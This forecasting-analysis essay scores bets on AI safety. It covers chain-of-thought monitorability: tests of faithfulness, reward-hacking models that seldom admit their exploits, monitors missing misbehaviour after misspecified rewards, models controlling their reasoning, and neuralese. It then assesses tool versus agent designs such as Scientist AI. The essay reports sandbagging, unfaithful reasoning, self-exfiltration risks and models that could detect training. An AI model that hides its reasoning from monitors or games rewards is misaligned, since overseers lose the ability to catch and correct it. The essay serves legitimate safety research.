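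Quoting only the boldest founders of AI makes the whole field look worse than it was. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Both were too optimistic, but they did not speak for everyone. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent thought machines were more than fifty years away from adult human intelligence.

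In one dispute about Yudkowsky, a critic insisted that only a long series of scored forecasts counts as a track record, and that Yudkowsky had none. A defender objected that the critic was also spreading lists of Yudkowsky's bad predictions, which nobody could score by that standard either. The critic replied that when someone claims to have anticipated events well, it is reasonable to point out statements that look wrong. Both have a point. Unscored statements are weak evidence, but a grader who counts the bad ones has to count the good ones too.

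Using probabilities would prevent much of this quarrelling. Suppose one person gives each of ten dangers a 10 per cent chance, another gives each 1 per cent, and one of the ten happens. The first has an average Brier score of 0.090 and the second 0.098, so their records are almost equally good, although one will look right and the other wrong. A third person who gave every danger a 90 per cent chance also predicted the one that happened, but has a much worse score of 0.73.

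## Scoring the bet on readable chains of thought

In 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed making language models think out loud, so that people or programs could read the reasoning and step in before a model acted on it. The plan would require tests of whether a model really used the reasoning it wrote down, models that passed those tests, and tools that recognised reasoning people disapprove of, such as a plan to deceive. Lanham called the idea a sketch and warned that each of these might prove impossible.

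By 2025 the leading models wrote long chains of thought before answering, mainly because this made them better at tasks such as mathematics and coding. That July, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and 39 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the chance to monitor these texts a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when training and releasing models.

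Both proposals rely on the architectural claim that a model that reasons in readable text is safer than one that reasons only in its internal numbers, because an overseer can catch bad intentions before they do damage. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument for language agents relied on a similar idea.

### A description that fits every outcome

Korbak and colleagues titled their paper "Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety." In 2030, a supporter could say the title was right whether or not people can still read what models are thinking, by pointing to "opportunity" if they can and "fragile" if they can't. By contrast, someone who had given a 0.7 probability that monitorability would fall by the end of 2026 would get a Brier score of 0.09 if it fell and 0.49 if it didn't. The paper gives no such probability, so its title deserves no credit for either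 outcome.

The paper itself is much more precise than its title, and several of its claims could turn out to be false:

- Models have to write out their reasoning to complete sufficiently difficult tasks.
- By default, people can understand what they write.
- Monitors that read this text can catch misbehaviour more effectively than monitors that see only actions.
- Training that rewards only correct results may cause the text to drift away from legible English.
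- Rewarding the text itself, for instance for being short or inoffensive, may make it a less faithful record of how the model decides.
- Models with new architectures that reason internally might not write down any of their thoughts, and would then lose the safety advantage.

The last three claims are hedged with "may" or "might", so hardly any result could refute them. A scorer can make them stricter by adding "other things being equal" and comparing two training runs. For example, if researchers reward one copy of a model for tidy reasoning and leave another copy alone, the first copy's text should reveal less about its behaviour. The stricter claims could still be tested even if every company stopped using readable reasoning.

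Korbak and colleagues left open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They thought many of the worst probably do, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, but that not all dangerous actions do. A scorer should not treat their view as a firm prediction.

### Two readings taken from 2025

Anyone who chooses how to read the bet now already knows how the models of 2026 turned out. It is therefore safest to take the readings from texts published in 2025. The modest reading comes from Korbak and colleagues, who described monitoring as a valuable extra layer of safety:

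- *Modest reading.* With the leading models of 2026, a monitor that reads the chain of thought as well as the actions detects misbehaviour better than one that sees only the actions.

The demanding reading comes from Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. In a safety case, a developer argues step by step that its system will probably not cause a disaster. Schulz explained what such an argument would have to establish if it relied on monitoring, without claiming that anyone could yet establish it:

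- *Demanding reading.* The leading models of 2026 cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and monitors reliably recognise dangerous plans in that reasoning.

The first reading can be true even if the second is false. For example, a smoke alarm that detects half of all fires is worth having, but it doesn't justify removing the fire doors.

### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide the bet into five conditions. The model must need its chain of thought, the text must be readable, it must reflect the model's computation, a monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the text must reveal something that the model's actions don't. Someone who gives each condition a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a 59 per cent chance.

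#### The model must need the text

A language model passes each word fragment, or token, up through a stack of layers. To send a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model has to write it as a token and read it. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out roughly 100 steps in a row before it has to write something, so it has to write text along the way to complete a task that needs 10,000. This is why Korbak and colleagues expected hard tasks to require written reasoning.

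The argument limits the number of steps, but we can't infer from it how much a model can achieve within that limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, reports that Astra can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without written reasoning. These include tasks that require an immediate number, so the model can't do its working in the answer instead. OpenAI also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold.

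Whether this counts against the 2025 claim depends on what "sufficiently difficult" means. If it means "too difficult to do without text", the claim can never fail. But if a scorer had listed 100 tasks in 2025 that no model could do without written reasoning, and Astra could now do 40 of them without it, the claim would have failed for those 40. Korbak and colleagues warned that fewer tasks would require text as models learned to do more complex reasoning internally, but they gave no date or rate.

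The dangerous tasks matter most for safety. Schulz suggests running the usual tests for dangerous abilities with the chain of thought switched off. These tests can overestimate what a model can do without written reasoning if it does its working in the answer. They can also underestimate it, because some models do better when allowed to produce meaningless filler tokens, which give them more room to compute.

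#### The text must be readable

When Lanham made her proposal, a reader objected that a model rewarded for correct conclusions would pack more meaning into each word than people do, and so drift from ordinary language. That was a good forecast. Davies and Bearman cite research by Schoen and colleagues that found leading models using words in ways that look unnatural to people. They also mention a recent OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that included "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled to understand the excerpts alone.

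Davies and Bearman would have a language model rate each text's readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), after checking the model's ratings against people's. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise proposes a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate how legible a chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers.

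Google DeepMind already publishes legibility scores of the kind Davies and Bearman want. They quote its report on Gemini 4 Argon, released in autumn 2026, which calls the model's reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The same report says that monitoring Argon is "more challenging compared to past models". Readability is therefore not enough, but it is the condition least likely to fail unnoticed, because people can tell when they don't understand a text.

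#### The text must reflect the computation

The best-known tests of this condition are from Anthropic. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), its researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

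In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of the questions. In most of the test environments, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of their chains of thought.

These results are evidence against treating a chain of thought as an honest account of how a model reached its answer. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about hard tasks, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything. Schulz borrows a distinction from Emmons and colleagues between text the model needs to reach its answer and text that only justifies an answer it could have reached without writing. Emmons and colleagues found that 2025 models reported their steps faithfully when they needed the text. So the 25 per cent figure does not mean that a model planning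 a long cyberattack would mention the plan only a quarter of the time.

OpenAI found a similar problem in Astra. In a test on health questions called "Patient Opinion", adding information to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought justified each answer as if Astra had reached it independently. Its final answers did cite the added information more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed this.

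Davies and Bearman say that no single test detects every kind of unfaithful text. Tests that give the model hints can reveal justifications it invented afterwards. Researchers can test whether a model uses its text at all by altering or deleting parts of it and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also reword the text without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact words carried information that a reader could not see. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its recent audits, though less of it in its more powerful models.

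#### A monitor must catch the harm

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when developers reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. They trained two versions of each of three open models, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a reward that didn't. They did this for three tasks:

- The instructions set a word limit, but the wrong reward paid the model only for exceeding it.
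- The model compared two answers that people liked equally, and the wrong reward paid it to prefer answers by Google's Gemini to answers by Anthropic's Claude.
- The model wrote computer code, and the wrong reward paid it for passing some of the tests but not all of them.

Versions trained with the wrong reward misbehaved 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5 per cent for the others. A monitor that read the instructions and the chain of thought flagged only 18 per cent of the misbehaving attempts. In the first task, models wrote about how to stay within the word limit, then produced answers up to three times too long.

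One of the paper's measures multiplies the share of wrongly trained attempts that the monitor flags by the share of properly trained attempts that it clears. A monitor that flagged 80 per cent of the wrongly trained attempts and cleared 90 per cent of the properly trained ones would score 0.72. The average in this experiment was 0.17, while deciding by coin toss would score 0.25 on average.

Even so, the experiment is weak evidence about severe harm. Writing too much or favouring Gemini requires no plan, so the models had no need to mention it in their reasoning. The monitor also did not see the answers, and a simple word count would have caught every case in the first task. But these models were never told to hide anything, nor rewarded for the content of their reasoning. The problem arose from a mistaken reward for the output alone, which none of the four dangers listed by Korbak and colleagues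 quite covers.

Yan and Hewitt also found a promising remedy. They had a second language model study a range of attempts and their rewards, and describe what the reward seemed to favour. When they added this description to the training prompts, the models being trained wrote about the reward much more openly. One wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The two measures of monitorability rose by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points, although nobody had told the second model what the mistake was.

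Monitoring also works only when it is switched on. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said its monitoring of chains of thought would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. Some harm may also leave no trace in the reasoning. One of Lanham's readers compared this to how people usually drive species to extinction, by changing the environment for some other purpose without thinking about the species. An AI that never thought about hurting people would never write about it, so the monitor would have to work out the plan's consequences for itself.

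#### The text must add to what the actions show

OpenAI tests this condition directly. A model performs a task, and a second model, called a monitor, answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether it cheated. One monitor sees only the chain of thought, another sees only the actions and outputs, and a third sees everything. OpenAI compares their answers with known results.

Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than the one limited to actions. Actions alone were usually enough to detect highly destructive behaviour. But if a model deliberately does badly at safety research, its actions look the same as those of a model that is trying its best and failing, and only the reasoning might reveal the difference.

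Astra's chains of thought nonetheless revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. The monitor that saw everything also generally did worse with Astra, while the one that saw only actions did better, so the advantage of reading the chains of thought appears to have narrowed. Part of the action-only improvement is not reassuring, because in one test Astra was worse at hiding a leak of confidential figures.

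OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter chains of thought. More of them are empty or nearly so, and they often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared texts of equal length. But companies pay for every token, so a model that reasons briefly is cheaper to run. It is also faster, and customers may prefer it even though its reasoning reveals less.

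### What developers have confirmed

The three companies describe a similar trend. OpenAI calls Astra's decline in monitorability "substantial". Google DeepMind finds Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns, especially about its powerful Mythos-class models.

Developers also report how well a model can control its chain of thought when instructed to, for instance by leaving out certain words. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak cited models' frequent failure to do this as a reason to expect their reasoning to stay monitorable. OpenAI now says that Astra is "significantly more able" to control its chain of thought. Anthropic reported a slight increase in this ability from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found that Argon was no better at it than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting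 for text length. This reason for optimism is therefore weaker for Astra but has held up reasonably well for the other two models.

It is less clear whether any of these models has a new architecture. Press reports suggested that Astra is a "looped transformer", which sends its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. A model that runs 100 layers four times could carry out about 400 steps without writing anything. Looping would fit Astra's ability to do more without text, but better training might also explain that ability. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the design, and Raschka, who explains looped transformers in his newsletter, treats the reports as rumours.

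Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that OpenAI published a vague promise of "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" the same day The Information ran an article about Astra. The only relevant statement in the system card is that OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain why Astra controls its chain of thought better. This doesn't establish whether the architecture changed or, if it did, whether the change explains the wider range of tasks Astra can do without text.

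Outsiders can check very little of this. Davies and Bearman compared what the three companies had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that all three fully report how much the text adds to monitoring, but only partly report on the other four conditions. The companies use different tests, mostly private ones, so nobody can tell from the published figures which of Astra, Argon and Mythos 5.1 is hardest to monitor.

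### How the bet stands

The modest reading is true so far. In OpenAI's tests, reading the chain of thought still helped with Astra, though less than with its predecessor. A grader might reasonably want independent tests first, but OpenAI had little to gain by exaggerating a decline in its own product, so the benefit probably did decline.

The results here weaken the demanding reading but don't refute it. Its first half requires that a model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and the range of things Astra can do without it has grown considerably. Astra still seems unable to hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. The second half requires reliable monitors, and Yan and Hewitt's monitor missed most of the misbehaviour it was meant to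 detect, although that misbehaviour was mild.

Suppose an observer in 2025 gave a 50 per cent chance that the demanding reading would still hold for the leading models at the end of 2028. If a decline like Astra's has a probability of 0.3 if the reading will hold and 0.8 if it won't, the likelihood ratio is 0.375, and the observer should now lower the estimate to 27 per cent. An observer who thought that OpenAI could easily reverse the decline would choose two probabilities that were closer together and lower their estimate less.

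The full architecture claim is still void. Testing it would require comparing a leading model that reasons in text with an equally capable one that reasons internally, and no company has confirmed releasing the second kind. OpenAI's monitoring work compares ways of watching a model, which is useful but doesn't show that a model without readable reasoning would behave worse.

OpenAI's defence of releasing Astra depends on keeping these questions separate, because it says Astra is harder to monitor but better behaved. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour, since Astra is harder to monitor. If it caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 60 per cent of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 57 for Astra. Astra's total would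 still be 38 per cent lower, compared with 53 per cent lower when counting only flags. For the difference to disappear, the monitor would have to be more than twice as good at catching Sol's misbehaviour as Astra's, which is possible but would be a very large decline. As models become harder to monitor, figures like these will become less informative about safety.

### What forecasters expected

Schulz did something unusual for this subject and opened prediction markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money. Several of the questions concern "neuralese", reasoning that a model carries out in internal numbers instead of words. In late 2025, before Astra's release, *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* and *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* gave these probabilities ("SOTA" means state of the art):

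| By | At least one leading model | All leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 38% | 34% |
| 1 July 2027 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 January 2028 | 54% | 55% |
| 1 July 2028 | 57% | 59% |
| 1 January 2030 | 87% | 69% |

The figures for 2028 can't both be right. If all leading models use neuralese then at least one does, so the probability for "all" should never be higher than the probability for "at least one". Only a handful of people had placed bets, and nobody had corrected the prices. An even smaller market from July 2025, *Non-token based CoTs in SOTA reasoning models EOY 2026?*, implied a 74 per cent chance that at least one leading model would use such reasoning by the end of 2026, but that figure apparently reflected the opinion of a single trader.

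Other markets use slightly different criteria. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* stood at 70 per cent for the end of 2030, but it is meant to resolve as true if people can't follow the model's thinking. A looped transformer that wrote clear English might count in Schulz's markets but not in this one. Another of Schulz's Manifold markets, *By what date will encoded reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated*, concerns reasoning in which the words are ordinary but human experts can't follow the concepts. It gave 24 per cent by January 2027 and 34 per cent by January 2030. These figures imply that if it doesn't happen by the first date, there is only a 13 per cent chance of it in the following three years. That is hard to believe, and again very few people had bet.

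Schulz's resolution criteria are better than the prices. In the market on alien reasoning, for example, such reasoning counts only if it helps the model perform better, so random gibberish wouldn't qualify. Some questions about unreadable text also become void if no leading model still writes out its reasoning.

Even these careful rules may not settle the case of Astra. Under them, a model uses neuralese if its internal results can pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" before becoming a token. A looped transformer that always runs its layers four times might not qualify, while one that adjusts how many times it runs them probably would. If OpenAI doesn't publish the design, the market's creator will have to rely on rumours or guess.

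Written forecasts are often less precise. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a September 2026 LessWrong essay, says "chances are very high" that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer be able to do its present job. The forecast has a deadline, but scoring it would also require a numerical probability and a definition of that job. In *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a contributor argues that if neuralese makes models meaningfully better, every AI company will adopt it after dealing with the immediate problems in the models' behaviour. This claim can't be scored until someone achieves such an improvement.

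### Five statements to score later

The statements below and their probabilities are this reference's own proposals. Each statement concerns one of the five conditions, in order. A single architecture change could decide several at once, so five hits would not be five independent successes. "Flagship" means the model a company describes as its most capable at release. Ties count as false.

1. By 31 December 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will confirm in a published document that a model it has released can send internal results through the same layers more than once before writing the next token. Press reports do not count. *Probability: 0.55.*
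2. Google DeepMind's first flagship of 2027 will have an average legibility score of at least 3 on the scale from 0 to 4. If Google DeepMind releases no flagship that year, or publishes no such score by 31 March 2028, the statement is void. *Probability: 0.8.*
3. In the first study published in 2027 that repeats Anthropic's hint test on a model released that year by one of the three companies, the model will mention the hint in more than half of the cases where the hint changed its answer. If the study covers several such models, their average counts. If nobody publishes such a study in 2027, the statement is void. *Probability: 0.45.*
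4. In the system card for OpenAI's first flagship of 2027, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought will have a higher average score for the new model than for GPT-6 Astra, with both at medium reasoning effort. If OpenAI releases no flagship in 2027 or does not publish this comparison by 31 March 2028, the statement is void. *Probability: 0.4.*
5. In the same system card, a monitor that sees everything will have a higher average score for the new model than one that sees only its actions. The same rule makes the statement void if OpenAI does not publish both scores. *Probability: 0.9.*

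## Scoring the bet on non-agentic systems

A non-agentic system explains or predicts but has no goals of its own and does not act in the world. People have claimed since at least 2012 that such systems are safer than agents, but they have meant different kinds of systems, so a good score for one version of the claim may not apply to the others.

### From Google Maps to Scientist AI

Karnofsky (2012) based his case for tools on the idea that a programmer can separate choosing an action from carrying it out. He thought a tool would have no goals of its own and so no reason to trick anyone, unlike an oracle, which people often imagine as an AI with its own goals, locked in a box. For an agent, he put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that its goals were friendly. He gave no comparable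 figure for tools.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* also contains his answers to some objections. He argues that a tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it instead of collecting it itself. He also argues that a tool can help improve its own design, as long as the process stops after a set number of rounds and produces another tool.

Yudkowsky replied that telling an AI only to make suggestions doesn't specify how to build it. He argued that a system that solves hard problems can't examine every possible plan, so it needs its own way of searching for good ones, and then has to explain its choice. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People may be unable to check this prediction even with an explanation. If the designers then score the system on how its explanations affect people's beliefs, they give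 it an incentive to influence people. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval, since a car applies stability control without the driver's permission.

In a comment on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one critic argued that a safe tool is not much easier to design than a safe agent, but wrote, "I also don't mean to completely deny the existence of a safety differential." Tools could be somewhat safer even if safe ones are not much easier to design, so a scorer should grade the two claims separately.

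In 2016 Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would turn tools into agents, partly because agents are faster and cheaper. Suppose a planning program takes one second to choose a warehouse robot's next job, and a manager takes nine seconds to approve it. Even an infinitely fast program would increase the number of jobs by only 11 per cent, whereas removing the manager would multiply it by ten. Human oversight may also stop helping. In chess, people once improved on a computer's play by choosing among its suggested moves, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

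Gwern also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to study and how long to think can learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. He added that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool, though he admitted that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act. The argument concerns only capability, and an agent that could safely do nothing may still do something dangerous.

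In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of a superintelligent system as a single mind pursuing goals. His alternative, summarised later in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, which can include AI research. One service might translate documents while another designs circuits, with neither pursuing a goal beyond its task.

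Drexler thought in 2023 that his CAIS model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credits him with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system. A reader objected that this could mean millions of AIs with different values and memories, or merely that AI wouldn't be one gigantic network. Companies now run many copies of a few general models. The prediction was therefore right on the weaker reading and probably wrong on the stronger one, but neither result shows whether services are safer.

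Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They hoped that, among other uses, it would help people build even smarter AI more safely. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is developing the idea.

The table breaks these claims into the parts a scorable claim needs. None of the claims came with a date or a probability. The last row contains this report's own suggestions.

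| Field | Karnofsky, 2012 | Gwern, 2016 | Drexler, 2019 | Bengio and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured architecture | General AI that displays its best option | Agents, which he expects to win but does not call safer | Many bounded services | A predictor that explains data and has no goals |
| Comparator | General AI that carries out its best option | Tools that only classify, predict or advise | One general agent | AI agents that plan and act |
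| Safety property | No reason to deceive users | None | More ways for people to keep control | Lower risk that people lose control |
| Capability level | AGI | Any, but especially hard problems | General intelligence across all services | Enough to do science and check advanced agents |
| Condition | Choosing and acting are separate steps | No law or fear of disaster keeps agents out | Services together can do an agent's work | Training does not depend on the effects of the system's answers |
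| Date and probability | None | None | None | None |
| What would count against it | Tools deceive users as often as equally capable agents do | Most customers still prefer tools | One general agent does most of the work | A predictor built this way misleads people to reach a goal |

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Scientist AI has one part that generates possible explanations and another, an inference engine, that estimates how probable they are. Suppose ten websites claim that a herb cures migraine. An ordinary language model learns to predict such text, so it may repeat the claim. Scientist AI would instead record that ten websites made the claim and leave open whether the herb works.

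The generator might produce the hypothesis that all ten websites copied one advertisement. Suppose the inference engine assigns this a probability of 90 per cent, and puts the herb's chance of working at 4 per cent if they did and 30 per cent if they didn't. The herb's overall chance of working is then 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.066, or about 7 per cent. A user could also read the explanation behind this number.

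Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the two parts the Explainer and the Predictor. Their most important rule is that nothing may reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. It learns from a fixed set of data. If its forecast later changes the world, developers may record the result for a future training run, but may not use it to adjust the current model or choose between versions. Karnofsky's tool also treated its data as fixed, but his rule was about how the system runs, not how developers train it.

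The Predictor can also check agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the chance that it will cause harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the risk is too high. The system checks its own answers in the same way, by comparing the risk of answering with the risk of not answering. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 100 if it answers and 1 in 10,000 if it doesn't. Answering multiplies the odds of harm by about 101, so a program that allows at most a tenfold increase would withhold the answer.

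The Predictor's understanding limits how well the check works. Bengio said a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Scientist AI therefore has to match agents in intelligence even if nobody uses it to replace them.

### What the spread of agents tells us

People who look back at this debate tend to merge the safety claim with the success claim, which here is that non-agentic systems can stay non-agentic and still compete. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, written eleven years after Karnofsky's post, one reader credited him with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because companies were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. That is a reasonable verdict on what people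 build, but it doesn't address which kind of system is safer.

Suppose the rapid spread of language agents had a probability of 0.95 if Gwern was right about the pressure to build agents, and 0.4 if he was wrong. An observer who gave him a 50 per cent chance of being right should now give him 70 per cent. The same evidence might have a probability of 0.85 if tools are safer than agents, since the danger of agents would put off some buyers, and 0.9 if they are not. An observer who gave the claim that tools are safer a 50 per cent chance should now give it 49 per cent.

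The July break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence about safety. A system that could only produce text would have needed somebody to carry out the attack. But nobody gave the same tasks to a person acting on the advice of an equally capable predictor, so the incident doesn't show how much safer that arrangement would have been.

Scientific research is a fairer test of whether non-agentic systems can compete, because Bengio recommends Scientist AI for it. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports his opinion that we can enjoy the rewards of AI without agents. But Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a rival to Scientist AI, an agent with a similar name that takes a research project from idea to finished paper on its own. One of the agent's papers passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025. This shows that agents can do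 some research, but not that a predictor working with human scientists would do it worse.

Karnofsky's later change of mind is also easy to misread. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains how he became more worried about AI. According to the version on the website of Open Philanthropy, a funder, he had once guessed that experts had strong reasons for not worrying, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He changed his view as he got to know the field. He withdrew a guess about experts without saying that tools are no safer than agents, so a scorer should not record the change as an admission that he was wrong about the safety of tools.

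### Goals, loops and honest disasters

Some critics think that a good enough predictor could develop goals. Gwern wrote that dangerous planning inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Another worry is that forecasts can affect their own outcomes. If a trusted AI forecasts a 95 per cent chance that a bank will collapse, frightened customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. If the forecast is 2 per cent, the bank may survive. Both forecasts would be accurate, so an AI rewarded for accuracy after the event might learn to choose forecasts that make the world easier to predict.

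Bengio and colleagues answer that their training never uses the results of the Predictor's own forecasts. When several answers would each prove accurate once published, a separate program chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect. They also offer a mathematical bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

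If we sorted all the Predictors that could exist before training into groups that do about equally well on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a million and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a thousand. If *C* is a million, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

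The paper argues that *R* is small because serious harm would require the Predictor to give false reassurance in a coordinated way, across many questions or by a very large margin, and that *C* should be small because nothing in training rewards harmful results. These are good reasons to think this design would be less likely to scheme than one that developers reward for achieving goals. But they are not measurements, and training can favour some kinds of network over others that perform equally well. The paper admits that a hidden goal-seeking process could in principle survive inside the network, and that its method can't reveal beliefs the network can't put into words.

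A more practical objection is that people will connect a safe predictor to a program that acts on its answers. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, a system administrator, said he routinely writes a program that answers a question and, once it is reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky replied to a related argument, that people would build agents to gain power quickly. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of friendly AI, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents.

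That was a fair answer to MIRI, whose plan was to design friendly agents, but it means granting that tools need protection from their users. LawZero makes a similar concession in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which states that the safety argument does not by itself cover larger agents that contain the Predictor, and that LawZero is now researching such agents. If one of them causes harm, the original argument will not have failed, but it will be less reassuring to people who hoped to avoid building agents.

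A system without goals can also do great harm. Another commenter imagined people unknowingly taking over the world by following a big, complicated AI plan they didn't really understand. An honest summary might leave out the one side effect that matters. Karnofsky answered that people could inspect a tool's reasoning and test its suggestions before using them. Bengio and colleagues would add the guardrail, but their argument does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. In an interview reported by Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio accepted that even a safe method could do damage in the wrong hands and also called for strong governance.

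### What LawZero has published so far

LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025. It had about 30 million dollars and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World. Bengio said the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. In August the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms.

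LawZero's most important publication is its safety case of July 2026, which makes an argument about a system without testing one. It lists requirements for the program that separates claims from facts but doesn't provide a finished version. LawZero proposes experiments to check the safety case's assumptions, and their results would be much better evidence than the bound.

LawZero lists papers on its research page but no released model. One of the papers reports experiments in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models as the models processed one sentence of a text, then asked them which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, so a model might be able to notice that it is in training and behave differently. This result is a reason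 to worry about ordinary models, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would be safer.

The announcement of the safety case also says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Even if this is true, it does not answer Gwern's argument that customers want a system that does the job, not just one that gives accurate advice. Bengio said in January 2026 that he was increasingly confident of success within a reasonable time, but Infobae quotes no probability. He acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents. For now, the claim that Scientist AI is safer than agents is void, because nobody has built the two at equal capability and compared them.

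### Deciding in advance what counts as an agent

If a supposedly non-agentic system ever deceives people, its supporters may say that it must have been an agent after all, which would make their claim impossible to disprove. Critics can protect their own claim in the same way, by calling Google Maps an agent because drivers follow its directions and cause traffic jams.

Existing definitions leave room for dispute about whether a system counts as a tool or an agent. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to affect the world, each a matter of degree. This is sensible, but a scorer still needs a dividing line. Karnofsky described a tool both as something that displays its answers and as something without motivations. A chatbot that only prints text meets the first description. If it learned to flatter users because they rewarded it for pleasing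 answers, a critic could call it a deceitful tool, while a supporter could say it had a motive and so was never a tool.

This reference proposes that a system should count as non-agentic only if it meets four conditions:

- *Training.* Developers did not reward or select it for the effects of its answers, including whether people liked them, or for completing tasks by acting.
- *Memory.* It keeps no notes of its own from one question to the next.
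- *Output.* Its answers go to a person, or to a program that can only block actions. It can't run code, use outside tools or send messages.
- *Capability.* It does some specified job well. One forum writer admitted that an idle rock would satisfy his own definition of a tool-like system.

A scorer can check the first three conditions from technical records and the fourth with an ordinary test of ability. The scorer should check all four and assign the label before anyone looks for misbehaviour, then keep that label however the system turns out to behave. If the records later prove false, the scorer may correct the label, but only by the same rules.

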